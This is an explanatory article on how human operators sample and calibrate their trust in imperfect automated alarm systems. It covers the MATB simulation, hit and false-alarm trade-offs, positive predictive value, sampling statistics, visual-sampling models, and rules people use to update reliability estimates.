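# How Operators Sample Imperfect Automated Signalling Systems to Calibrate Their Trust

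## What is an imperfect signalling system, and what does it mean to trust it the right amount?

A signalling system is an automated detector that monitors a process and signals to a human operator whether the process is normal or needs attention. Flight decks, automated factories and power plant control rooms depend on such systems. Every such system sometimes errs, so operators have to judge how far to trust it. Much of their evidence comes from observing the system's behaviour and, where the display allows it, the readings behind the signal.

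An operator in a flight simulation uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a dotted square, which represents keeping the aircraft on its route. A red warning box lights up above four gauges that show the temperature and pressure of two engines. If a pointer has reached the end of its gauge, the warning is true, and the operator must click that gauge with a mouse to correct the fault. If all four pointers are near the middle, the warning is false, and the operator only has to acknowledge it. The operator has to look at the gauges to tell whether the warning is true, and the circle keeps drifting in the meantime.

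In *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) put undergraduates in this position for two 20-minute blocks. They used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a simulation that appears often in this research.

### The MATB display

*The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* (1992) describes a task battery that Comstock and Arnegard built at NASA's Langley Research Center to resemble an aircraft crew's work while letting people without flight training take part. The screen has several windows that all run at once.

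The monitoring window, in the upper left, has two warning lights above four vertical gauges. Each gauge's pointer normally moves within one unit of the centre of its scale, and a fault shifts this range up or down. When the operator selects the right gauge, the pointer returns to the centre and stays still for a second and a half, and a yellow bar lights up as confirmation. If the operator does nothing, the fault clears itself after a set time. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software for Human Performance and Workload* (Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues, 2011), the guide to the current version, gives a sample configuration with 10 seconds for a gauge and 15 for a light. If the signalling system gives no signal during a fault and the operator is looking elsewhere, the fault clears without leaving anything on the screen from which the operator could learn that the system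 failed.

The tracking window, with its circle and dotted square, sits at the top centre. Below it is a fuel system of six tanks and eight pumps. The two main tanks drain continuously, and the operator switches pumps on and off to keep each at 2,500 units. Some pumps fail and turn red, and the operator has to work around them. The full battery also includes a timeline that previews the next eight minutes and a radio task, in which the operator must pick out messages for one call sign and retune the radios. Experimenters often switch off the timeline and radio task, as Sato and colleagues did.

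In the 1992 design, the lights were a small task separate from the gauges, with their own faults. Later experimenters made the red light a signalling system by linking it to the gauges, and could then decide in advance exactly when it would be wrong.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, described the general arrangement and called the human the "alerted monitor". The detector makes a preprogrammed decision about the state of the process. When it raises an alarm, the human may examine the data, confirm or reject the detector's decision, and act. The human and the detector both work from noisy evidence, which partly overlaps.

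A detector of this kind has four possible outcomes. An alarm during a fault is a hit, and silence during a fault is a miss. An alarm without a fault is a false alarm, and silence without a fault is a correct rejection.

Misses and false alarms are linked because the detector's input is noisy. Suppose the detector reads a temperature. Readings from healthy engines vary around one value, those from faulty engines vary around a higher one, and the two ranges overlap. The designer has to choose a threshold above which the alarm sounds, and wherever it is set, some healthy engines will be above it and some faulty ones below. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms, while raising it does the reverse. Only a better sensor or algorithm, which reduces the overlap, can reduce both errors at once.

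Designers usually prefer false alarms to missed faults. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, call setting very low thresholds an engineering "fail-safe" approach, adopted because a missed fault in a dangerous process generally does more harm than a needless warning. Sorkin and Woods found that the best threshold for the detector alone is generally not the best for the detector and human together, because people monitor differently depending on the alarms and the rest of their workload. Detecting more faults helps little if the operator has stopped looking into alarms.

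### One system, several reliabilities

A system's reliability cannot be a single number, though people speak of it as one. To see why, suppose a detector makes 10,000 checks, and 1% of them involve a fault. It catches 95% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of the healthy checks.

| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 hits | 495 false alarms | 590 |
| Silence | 5 misses | 9,405 correct rejections | 9,410 |
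| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector is right in 9,500 of the 10,000 checks, so it is 95% accurate overall. Yet of its 590 alarms only 95 are true, which is 16%. This share is the positive predictive value, and it follows from the rates:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × fault rate) ÷ (hit rate × fault rate + false-alarm rate × share of healthy checks)

= (0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

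The proportion of true alarms is low because faults are rare. If the process were faulty half the time, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be true. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that even a very sensitive detector with a very strict threshold often has a low positive predictive value, because dangerous conditions seldom occur. By contrast, 9,405 of the 9,410 silences in the example are correct, or 99.9%. An operator's impression of the detector's reliability can therefore depend on whether they judge it by its alarms or its silences.

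Overall accuracy can mislead in the other direction too. A detector that never sounds would be right in 9,900 of these checks, which makes it 99% accurate.

If the healthy and faulty readings form bell curves of equal width, and the designer raises the threshold until only 1% of healthy checks set off the alarm, the detector catches about 83 of the 100 faults instead of 95. False alarms fall from 495 to 99, and the share of alarms that are true rises from 16% to about 46%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how operators respond to an alarm that is usually false.

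The same ambiguity appears in the experiments, where reliability figures close to 70% describe three different kinds of performance. Sato and colleagues called their system 70% reliable. In each block it gave 28 true alarms and 12 false ones and never missed a fault, so the 70% is a positive predictive value and the hit rate was 100%. Operators should doubt this system's alarms but can safely assume there is no fault when it is silent. Onnasch and colleagues used "reliability" for the share of faults that the system flagged. Their least reliable version, at 68.75%, flagged 11 of the 16 faults in a block and never gave a false alarm, so operators should act on its alarms immediately and suspect a missed fault when it is silent. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) used a 70% reliable assistant that pointed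 an arrow at a target in an aerial image in 70% of trials and at a random place in the rest.

None of the three figures includes correct rejections, when the system is rightly silent. There is a practical reason to leave them out in continuous monitoring, because the number in a quiet ten minutes depends on how finely the time is divided.

### What trust is, and what it rests on

Sato and colleagues, like much of the field, use the definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator who can see every gauge all the time doesn't need to trust the red box, and one with nothing to lose from a missed fault has little reason to. Laboratory studies can create uncertainty more easily than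 vulnerability. In the experiment by Sato and colleagues, for example, the students worked for course credit, and missing a fault could not cause a real engine fire.

Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, which for the operator at the joystick means the true and false alarms it has given so far. Process is how the automation works and whether its method suits the situation. An operator who knows that the red box lights when a pointer crosses a fixed limit can trust it on the basis of process, and can also guess when it will go wrong. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as intended. These three grounds correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, which researchers have found to underlie trust between people.

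People also reason from one basis to another. A long record of correct alarms suggests a sound algorithm, and knowing the algorithm lets an operator predict performance they have not yet seen. Lee and See argue that trust based on several bases tends to be robust, while trust based on only one can be volatile. Looking at the system gives operators evidence of its performance and, less directly, its process, but very little about its purpose, which they mostly learn from training, manuals and colleagues. If looking less often lowers trust by depriving operators of evidence, performance-based trust should fall first.

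### The right amount

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust". Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate undertrust with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

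A good match on average between trust and capability is not enough, so Lee and See add resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An operator whose trust hardly changes when a system goes from catching half of all faults to catching nearly all of them has poor resolution, even if that trust is right for some system in between. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. A signalling system may be excellent on temperature and poor on pressure, or may go wrong only during engine start. An operator with a single overall level of trust will then trust it too little where it works well and too much where it works badly.

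Calibrating trust requires a standard to measure it against. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers have extended calibration to AI advice on open-ended decisions, where nobody can say what the correct output would have been. This objection does not apply to an engine gauge, because the pointer is either at the end of its scale or not, and in the MATB the experimenter scripted the faults beforehand. With signalling systems, it is harder to decide which of several kinds of reliability trust should match.

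One answer is to divide the operator's response in two. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested that users' trust in warning systems may have two dimensions, and Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, later set them out as two forms of response. Compliance is acting when the system warns. Reliance is refraining from action when the system is silent. Compliance makes sense to the degree that alarms are true, and reliance to the degree that silences are. The operator in the experiment by Sato and colleagues had reason for full reliance and guarded compliance, and the operator with the miss-prone system of Onnasch and colleagues had reason for the opposite. Whether people do adjust the two separately, and how false alarms and misses change what they do, is an empirical matter for a later section. (Lee and See use "reliance"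 more broadly, for any use of automation. Here it has Meyer's narrower sense, and "dependence" covers both responses.)

### Belief, attitude and act

A belief about a system's reliability, such as "about two alarms in three are true", is easily confused with trust in the system or the act of depending on it. Trust is an attitude that grows out of such beliefs and includes a feeling of confidence or wariness. Lee and See order the three as belief, trust and dependence, following the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit.

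Circumstances often keep operators from acting on their trust in a system, so they may depend on it more or less than they trust it. An operator may be sure that five alarms in six are false and still investigate every one, because missing an engine fire is far worse than checking a gauge needlessly. Another may trust the system completely and still check it, because the gauges are close by and the other tasks demand little attention. A third may have come to doubt the system but be too busy with the joystick to watch the gauges, and so seems to an observer to depend on it heavily. Workload can therefore lower trust while raising dependence, and a researcher who measured only behaviour would wrongly conclude that trust had risen.

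Chancey, Handley and colleagues propose in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* that trust mediates the effect of a system's errors on an operator's dependence only when the operator has a salient choice and takes some risk by depending on the system. When the task leaves no choice, we can infer little about operators' attitudes from their behaviour.

### How researchers measure each one

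The belief is the simplest to measure, because researchers can ask for a number. Onnasch and colleagues asked participants how reliable the system had been on a scale from 0% to 100%, so that each answer could be compared with the true figure. Participants whose system flagged 87.5% of faults put its reliability at 80% on average, an underestimate of more than seven points. The weakness of this measure is that each participant may take "reliable" to mean hits, true alarms or something vaguer.

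Researchers measure the attitude with questionnaires, and two appear repeatedly. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) laid the groundwork for a scale of 12 statements, such as "I am wary of the system", that people rate from 1 to 7. The scale came from a study of which words people connect with trust and distrust, rather than from a particular theory. The expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) criticises this development because the tests used single words while the finished scale uses statements, and the original work did not report how the words became statements. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale biases ratings upwards. This is most harmful when someone reads a score as an absolute level of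 trust, and less so when an experimenter compares two conditions that share the bias.

The second questionnaire comes from Chancey and colleagues, who adapted an earlier one on trust in computers to fit Lee and See's three bases. It has 13 statements rated from 1 to 12, with five on performance, five on process and three on purpose. One of the performance items reads "The automated aid's advice reliably helps me perform well." Agreeing with this is close to believing that the aid is reliable, so a drop in performance-based trust may partly be a drop in estimated reliability. The purpose items are about whether the operator would believe the aid's advice without being certain that it was correct. None of them mentions the designers or their intentions, so they measure something closer to faith. Sato and colleagues gave both questionnaires to the same people and found that task load affected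 performance and process scores but had no clear effect on the Jian scale. They take this as a sign that the two questionnaires measure different things.

Neither questionnaire measures calibration directly. A score of 45 out of 60 on the performance items does not correspond to any hit rate or predictive value, so researchers cannot tell whether it is too high or too low. If they show that trust changed while the system stayed the same, they know that trust was wrong in at least one of the two conditions, but they need a further measure, such as a percentage estimate, to tell which.

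The third kind of evidence is behaviour. For compliance, experimenters record whether and how quickly the operator responds to an alarm. Sato and colleagues told participants to click on every alarm, true or false, so response speed is better evidence of their attitude than the click itself. Reliance is harder to observe because it means doing nothing. Benk and Sokol note that studies of AI advice tend to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance by how often users follow the advice. Using the same measure for both fails to distinguish users' attitudes from their actions.

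The last measure is dwell time, the proportion of time that the operator's eyes rest on one part of the display. An eye tracker records the operator's gaze position many times a second, and the researcher adds up the time spent in fixations, or pauses of the gaze, inside each marked region of the screen. In a 20-minute block, a dwell time of 0.10 on the monitoring window means the operator looked at it for two minutes. Onnasch and colleagues also separated periods with an alarm from periods without one. Looking at the gauges while the system is silent is a sign of low reliance, since an operator who fully relied on silence would have no reason to look.

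Dwell time is the usual proxy for sampling, but a rough one. Sato and colleagues and Onnasch and colleagues treated the whole monitoring window as one area, so their figures combine looks at the signal with looks at the raw data behind it. An operator can also notice a red light in peripheral vision while looking at the tracking task, which adds nothing to dwell time. Longer dwell time doesn't always mean more evidence. An operator who glances at the gauges for half a second at each of the 40 alarms in a block learns in 20 seconds whether each alarm was correct, while one who watches the gauges for two minutes between alarms may not see the system tested at all.

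## How much would an operator have to see to know how reliable a system is?

Suppose an operator checks the gauges after every alarm and finds that seven of the first ten alarms were true. The obvious estimate is that 70% of the system's alarms are true, but quite different rates would also fit this count. If only half of the system's alarms were true, the operator would still see seven or more true alarms in ten about 17% of the time, and if 85% were true, the operator would see seven or fewer about 18% of the time.

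A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The Wilson interval is a standard formula for proportions that works well in small samples. If an operator has checked n alarms and found a share p of them true, the range has these two ends:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, and about 95 in 100 such intervals contain the true value. The table shows how the interval narrows as an operator checks more alarms and keeps finding 70% of them true.

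| Alarms checked | Found true | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 40 | 28 | 55% to 82% |
| 80 | 56 | 59% to 79% |
| 160 | 112 | 62% to 77% |
| 320 | 224 | 65% to 75% |

Halving the range of uncertainty takes about four times as many alarms. Participants in Sato and colleagues' study had 40 alarms in each 20-minute block, so a student who checked every alarm in a block still could not tell whether 60% or 80% of the system's alarms were true in the long run. Estimating that percentage to within five points takes about 320 alarms, which would be eight blocks in the study or 320 shifts in a control room with one alarm per shift.

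Even these figures are optimistic. The formula assumes that the operator remembers every result, that the system's reliability stays constant and that each alarm is independent of the others. In practice, false alarms often come in runs, for example when a sensor is faulty, and 40 such alarms provide less information than 40 independent ones.

### A record without errors

An operator who has seen n outputs and no errors can use the "rule of three", which says that the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the system errs with probability e each time, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives e ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

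Twenty correct outputs are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 15%, and 300 with a rate of up to 1%. In the experiment by Sato and colleagues, the system caught all 28 faults in a block. Even a student who had watched every gauge throughout could conclude only that the system missed fewer than a fifth of faults, and could not quite rule out a miss rate of a tenth.

One operator cannot see enough faults to confirm that a system is very reliable. To show that a system misses no more than one fault in 1,000, an operator would have to see it catch about 3,000 faults without a miss. At one fault a day, that takes more than eight years. The operator therefore has to rely mostly on the designers' tests, the pooled records of many users or an understanding of how the system works.

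### Alarms and silence as evidence

The operator knows to look when the warning light comes on. The detector in the earlier example gave 590 alarms, 95 of them true. An operator who checked all 590 would know the positive predictive value quite well, with a 95% interval from 13% to 19%.

Evidence about silence takes much more effort to collect. The same detector was silent in 9,410 checks, and 5 of those silences were misses. Nothing on the display distinguishes them from the rest, so the operator would have to inspect about 1,900 silent checks, on average, to find each miss, which would take about half an hour at one second per inspection. To have a 95% chance of finding even one miss, the operator would need about 5,600 inspections.

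An operator who checks only the alarms cannot learn the hit rate, however many alarms they check, because they never find out how many faults set off no alarm. A second detector could also give 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, but in a process with 190 faults instead of 100. Its alarm record would look the same as the first detector's, but it would catch only half the faults, while the first catches 95%.

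The figure of 1,900 inspections depends on how finely the example divides time, and faults that last a while are easier to find. In the MATB's sample configuration, a gauge fault clears itself after 10 seconds. An operator who glanced at all four gauges every 10 seconds would make 120 glances in 20 minutes and see every miss. One who glanced every 30 seconds would see about a third of them.

Outside the laboratory, operators discover some misses later through their consequences, such as an engine that overheats. People can also overlook a change in plain view. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) used 25 studies of unexpected events to model how pilots fail to notice them. They point out that failing to notice inconspicuous, unexpected events outside central vision has contributed to many aircraft accidents. A gauge fault that the automation misses in the MATB is one such event, because the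 pointer shifts but no light comes on. Operators who mostly look when the light is on will therefore know a good deal about a system's false alarms but very little about its misses.

### An uncertain estimate is not a low one

Fewer unbiased observations make an operator's estimate of a system's capability less certain, but they do not make it lower. Some human-factors researchers hold that busy operators sample a system too little to judge its capability and therefore trust it less, but statistically, lower trust does not follow from too little sampling.

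Suppose 70% of a system's alarms are true. If a thousand operators each check 10 alarms and another thousand each check 40, the average estimate will be about 70% in both groups, but the standard deviation will be about 14 percentage points in the first group and 7 in the second. Checking fewer alarms would therefore make busy operators disagree more with one another, and some would trust the system too much, but it would not by itself lower their average trust.

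One candidate is what operators expected beforehand. An optimist might start as if 9 of 10 earlier alarms had been true, and give those imaginary alarms the same weight as real ones. After 10 real alarms, 7 of them true, the combined record is 16 in 20, or 80%. After 40 real alarms, 28 of them true, it is 37 in 50, or 74%, so this operator trusts the system more after sampling less. A pessimist who starts at 5 in 10 reaches 60% after 10 alarms and 66% after 40. Sampling less keeps operators closer to their initial expectations, so it lowers trust only if they started by underestimating the system.

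Another possible explanation is that operators register some outcomes more often than others. Someone who registered all 12 false alarms in a block but only half of the 28 true ones would count 14 true alarms out of 26, or 54%, when the actual figure was 70%. Observing more alarms with the same bias would not correct the error.

Operators may also dislike uncertainty itself. The best estimate of reliability is 70% after both 10 and 40 alarms, but the lower end of the interval rises from 40% to 55%. An operator who judged the system by its lowest plausible reliability would therefore trust it less after 10 alarms than after 40. The next section takes up the empirical question of which of these things people actually do.

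### How often to look

Engineers have also studied sampling by working out how often a person must look at a continuously moving display. In the 1960s, the human-factors researcher John Senders borrowed an answer from communications engineering. *On Senders’s Models of Visual Sampling Behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) explains his models with worked examples.

The Nyquist–Shannon theorem applies to signals made up of many waves added together. A signal's bandwidth, W, is the frequency of its fastest wave, in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). According to the theorem, an observer must take at least 2W readings a second to reconstruct the signal. For a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz, the observer must therefore look at least 0.96 times a second, or nearly once every second.

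Looks take time, so Senders multiplied this rate by the length of a look, D, to find the share of an operator's time that each dial requires:

attentional demand = 2W × D

If each look lasts 0.3 seconds, the 0.48 Hz pointer takes up 2 × 0.48 × 0.3 = 0.288, or about 29%, of the operator's time. Once the total for all the dials exceeds 100%, the operator cannot keep up with them.

Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, recounts how Senders tested the idea. Five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Film of their eyes showed that looks per second followed the line 0.05 + 2.44W, close to the theory. When five high-school students watched six dials, the line was much flatter (0.18 + 0.61W). They looked at the fastest dial about half as often as the theorem requires, and at the slowest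 more than three times as often.

The theory does not explain this difference. The bandwidths on each panel add up to 1.20 Hz, so Senders's formula gives both panels the same total demand if all looks are equally long. An observer who reads a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only W looks a second, but that would apply to both panels. Senders suggested that people forget where the slow pointers were and look again to refresh their memory, which would leave less time for the fast ones.

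Senders also thought it unrealistic to assume that people look at fixed intervals. He compared monitoring to reading beside a swimming pool while an infant crawls nearby. The reader will look up sooner if the infant was near the edge at the last look, and sooner still if it was heading for the water. Similarly, an operator should return soon to a pointer that was close to its limit and can leave one that was far from it. Senders called this conditional sampling, but he could not test it because his film did not record what the pointers were doing.

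### What modern eye tracking added

Eisma and two co-workers repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second. The students watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the space bar at each crossing. Their looks followed the line 0.20 + 0.64W, almost the same as Senders's. But they also sampled conditionally, as Senders had suspected. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and they were also more likely to look at a pointer when it was moving fast.

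The students in the replication also needed hardly any practice. Senders trained his participants for at least ten hours because he thought they had to learn how fast each pointer tended to move. The students had only 20 seconds to get familiar with a single dial, yet they already looked more at the faster dials in the first 15 seconds of the videos. The layout mattered more than practice. The slope of the line was 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the panel and 0.44 in the layout that required the most eye movement. Even so, the students detected only about half of the crossings.

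If the students had not learned the bandwidths, they must have been using some other cue, most likely movement at the edge of their vision. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) tested this with 33 students in *Expectancy or Salience?*. In half of the trials, students could see only a circle slightly larger than one dial, which moved with their gaze. The slope fell from 0.47 to 0.095, and the share of crossings that students detected fell from 46.8% to 31.1%. Much of what had looked like knowledge of the dials' bandwidths was a response to motion in peripheral vision.

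Even with the window, students shifted their attention towards the faster dials during each one-minute trial, which suggests that they were learning where to look. The dials changed places in the next video, so the students had little chance to form lasting expectations. An operator who has used the same panel for years may depend less on peripheral motion.

For someone who needs to find a signalling system's misses, the result is discouraging. The dials in these experiments swung widely, whereas a fault in the MATB merely shifts the narrow range in which a pointer moves. With so little movement to catch the eye, finding a miss depends on deliberate looks at gauges that nearly always turn out to be normal. (How often an ideal monitor should look at automation that almost never fails is a separate problem, which Moray and Inagaki raised and a later section covers.)

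### Expectancy and value

Some displays are worth watching even if they seldom change, so bandwidth cannot be the only thing that matters. In 1950, Fitts, Jones and Milton recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. The psychologist Neville Moray later objected that the pilots might have looked most at the instruments that moved fastest. Fitts and his colleagues had not recorded the instrument readings, so nobody could check this from their data.

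The psychologist Christopher Wickens's SEEV model allows for both explanations. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman and McCarley, 2017) describes the four mechanisms that guide attention in the model and give it its initials. Salience is how strongly something stands out, as a flashing light does. Effort is the work of moving the eyes or head to reach it. Expectancy, which includes the effect of Senders's bandwidth, is how likely the operator thinks it is that something new will appear. Value is how much the information matters to the task. Salience, expectancy and value make the operator more likely to look at a given area, and effort makes the operator less likely to do so.

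To get the most useful information from each look, an operator would choose where to look based on expectancy and value alone. Salience and effort can bring the operator closer to that ideal or further from it, depending on the layout of the display. Designers can help by making the most valuable signals the most salient and by placing displays that operators often need to consult close together.

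The model predicts where pilots look well. Wickens and Sebok tested an extended version against pilots' scanning of a realistic, automated Boeing 747 cockpit, and the SEEV part predicted how the pilots distributed their attention with a correlation of 0.85. However, the model's factors are hard to separate. Eisma notes that a faster dial is also more salient, and that people may think it is more important.

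In the MATB, an alarm has high salience, and its value is high because the operator has to respond to it. The tracking window has high expectancy because the circle never stops drifting. When the alarm is silent, the gauges don't stand out, the operator expects them to be normal, and checking them means looking away from the circle. Even an operator who knows that a missed fault would be serious may seldom look, because the chance of finding one at any given moment is so small. SEEV gives a reason to expect that operators will check alarms far more readily than silence, in addition to the difference in what each kind of check requires.

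### A harder tracking task

Senders's formula also gives a rough estimate of how much more often an operator needs to look at another task when that task becomes more demanding. If an experimenter raises the bandwidth of the disturbance that pushes the circle off centre from 0.06 to 0.12 Hz, the operator needs to look at the tracking window 0.24 times a second instead of 0.12. Over a 20-minute block, that is 288 looks instead of 144.

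The time left for everything else depends on how long each look lasts. If a look lasts 0.3 seconds, tracking takes about 4% of the operator's time at the lower bandwidth and 7% at the higher, so doubling the bandwidth makes almost no difference to the time left for the gauges. But operators with a joystick have to correct the circle's position as well as read it, which may take longer. If each look lasts 2 seconds, doubling the bandwidth raises tracking from 24% to 48% of their time and cuts what is left from 76% to 52%. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements, and Senders devised the formula for people who watch a display without steering.

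Even on the less favourable assumption, the operator has more than ten minutes of the block left. Half-second glances at the gauges after every alarm, and every 10 seconds to find misses, would take about 80 seconds. The time between looks at the circle is a tighter constraint than the total time available. These gaps last about 2 seconds at the higher bandwidth, compared with 6 at the lower, and the operator has to fit each glance at the gauges, each mouse click and all the work on the fuel system into them. A glance fits easily, but finding the right gauge and clicking on it may not. If operators under load look at the gauges for much less than 80 seconds, lack of time is probably not the whole explanation, and the priority they give to each task will matter too.

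## How do people turn what they see into a judgement of reliability?

An operator who has just checked an alarm has one new outcome to combine with the earlier ones. When researchers ask people to estimate reliability after every output, most people give the last few outputs much more weight than those outputs would have in a statistician's running count of right and wrong outputs.

Most of this research uses decision aids, which recommend an answer for every item, rather than alarms, which are usually silent. Participants see every output and usually see on screen afterwards whether it was right. Busy operators often have neither advantage, so participants in these experiments are learning under favourable conditions.

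### Estimates after every output

The most detailed data come from three experiments with undergraduates at the University of Western Australia. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports the two in which reliability changed most. Participants used a set of rules to classify vessels on a sea chart into six types, and said how confident they were. They then saw an automated recommendation, which they could accept or reject. On the next screen, they saw the correct answer beside their own and the aid's, and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct.

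Reliability here means the share of all recommendations that were correct. It shifted without warning, in eight patterns:

| Experiment | Condition | Reliability of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (120 vessels) | High | 90% for 40 vessels, then 75% |
| | Low | 60% for 40 vessels, then 75% |
| 2 (160 vessels) | Constant | 75% throughout |
| | Start-high | 95% and 55% in turn, changing every 40 vessels |
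| | Start-low | 55% and 95% in turn, changing every 40 vessels |
| 3 (160 vessels) | Large, medium or small drop | 90% for 40 vessels, then 30%, 50% or 70% for 40, then 90% |

On average, participants' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind and never fully reached it. The latest recommendation had a large effect on the estimates. After a period of low reliability, participants continued to give lower estimates even when the aid had recovered.

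Participants accepted the aid's advice more often when they thought it was more reliable than their own classifications. After a period of low reliability, however, their acceptance of advice diverged from their reliability estimates, so even a good measure of what operators believe may not reliably predict what they will do.

### The competing rules

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) used the answers of 240 of these students to compare eight accounts of how people update their judgement of reliability after each outcome. In the table, x is the latest outcome (1 if the aid was right, 0 if it was wrong), n is the number of outcomes so far, and c is how many of them were right.

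| Rule | Estimate after the latest outcome |
|---|---|
| Static Bayesian | (p + c) ÷ (p + q + n) |
| Delta rule | old estimate + α × (x − old estimate) |
| Two-kernel delta rule | a slow delta-rule estimate, or a fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold T |
| One sampled memory | a single past outcome, drawn from i outputs back with probability α(1 − α)ⁱ |
| Last or average | x with a fixed probability, otherwise the average of everything so far |
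| Contingent sampling | the average of what followed earlier runs identical to the last m outcomes |
| Change point | the Bayesian formula, counting only outcomes since the last change the person detected |
| No learning | a constant |

The static Bayesian rule is the running count. Its p and q work like the imaginary earlier alarms of the optimist in the previous section. After 40 real alarms, the optimist's estimate was 37 in 50, or 74%. One more false alarm lowers it to 37 in 51, or 72.5%. After 400 alarms, another false alarm would lower the estimate by only about 0.2 percentage points, because every outcome counts equally and there are many more of them.

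In the delta rule, the estimate moves towards the latest outcome by a fixed fraction of the gap between them, called the learning rate, α. If α is 0.1, someone who estimates the aid's reliability at 80% lowers the estimate to 72% after an error and raises it to 82% after a success, whether they have seen ten outputs or ten thousand. Older outcomes count for less, as an outcome i outputs before the latest has a weight of α(1 − α)ⁱ.

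The two-kernel version assumes that people keep two such estimates, with different learning rates. A wide gap between them suggests that something has changed, and people then switch to the fast one. In the first experiment's high-reliability group, the average starting estimate was 0.78, the slow rate 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the threshold 0.31. If the aid's first recommendation is wrong, the two estimates become:

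slow: 0.78 + 0.03 × (0 − 0.78) ≈ 0.757

fast: 0.78 + 0.35 × (0 − 0.78) ≈ 0.507

They differ by 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the person answers 76%. Continuing in the same way for two more vessels gives:

| Recommendation | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 76% | 51% | 25 points | 76% |
| Wrong | 73% | 33% | 40 points | 33% |
| Right | 74% | 56% | 18 points | 74% |

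Two errors in a row bring the answer down to 33%, and a single success restores it almost completely. These rates are group averages, and individuals differed. Someone with a threshold of 0.2 would have dropped to 51% after the first error.

### Which rule fitted

Strickland and colleagues scored each rule on how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two-kernel rule came first in seven of the eight conditions. It came second in the eighth, but only because of one participant who answered unusually. The plain delta rule came second in five conditions. It has only one learning rate, so it could not reproduce both the jump after the latest outcome and the slow drift over dozens of vessels.

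The running count matched participants' estimates poorly because it cannot give recent outcomes more weight. Contingent sampling did worse. The experimenters had fixed the number of errors in each small set of vessels, so a success was slightly more likely after an error than after another success. Someone who learned from these sequences would have raised their estimate after an error, but participants lowered theirs.

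The slow estimate also explains the lag and the drop's lasting effect. In the large-drop group, the average starting estimate was 84% and the average slow rate was 0.04. At those values, the slow estimate is still about 42% after 40 vessels at 30% reliability, and recovers only to about 80% after the next 40 at 90%.

No rule fitted everyone. For 83% of participants, one rule was clearly better than the rest, but the two-kernel rule fitted best for only 17% to 48% of these people, depending on the condition. The change-point rule, in which estimates stay the same until the evidence against them builds up and then jump, fitted best for as many as 37%. In the small-drop condition, 47% were best described as not learning at all. Some of them may not have been trying, but it is also easy to treat an aid as unchanged when its reliability drops from 90% to 70% for 40 vessels and then recovers. Answers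 were also noisy, typically scattered by 10 to 21 points around the two-kernel rule's predictions.

The slider may have influenced the result. It went back to 50% before each answer, which could have pulled answers towards the middle. In earlier research that favoured the change-point rule, the slider stayed at the participant's last answer, so making a small adjustment took more effort than leaving it alone.

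Giving recent outcomes extra weight is sensible if a system's reliability changes. An operator whose sensor has just failed, for example, should quickly discount its good record from last month. But if reliability never changes, this habit leads the operator to neglect older outcomes that are still useful evidence.

### Estimates from memory

The memory-based account of Lebiere and colleagues has no running estimate. They built it in ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and decision-making. Each use of an aid leaves a memory of the situation, the choice and the outcome. The strength of a memory depends on how often and how recently the same thing happened:

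strength = log(Σ t^−0.5) + random noise

Here t is the time since each occurrence. The simulated operator judges the aid by averaging the remembered outcomes, giving more weight to memories that are strong and that resemble the present situation.

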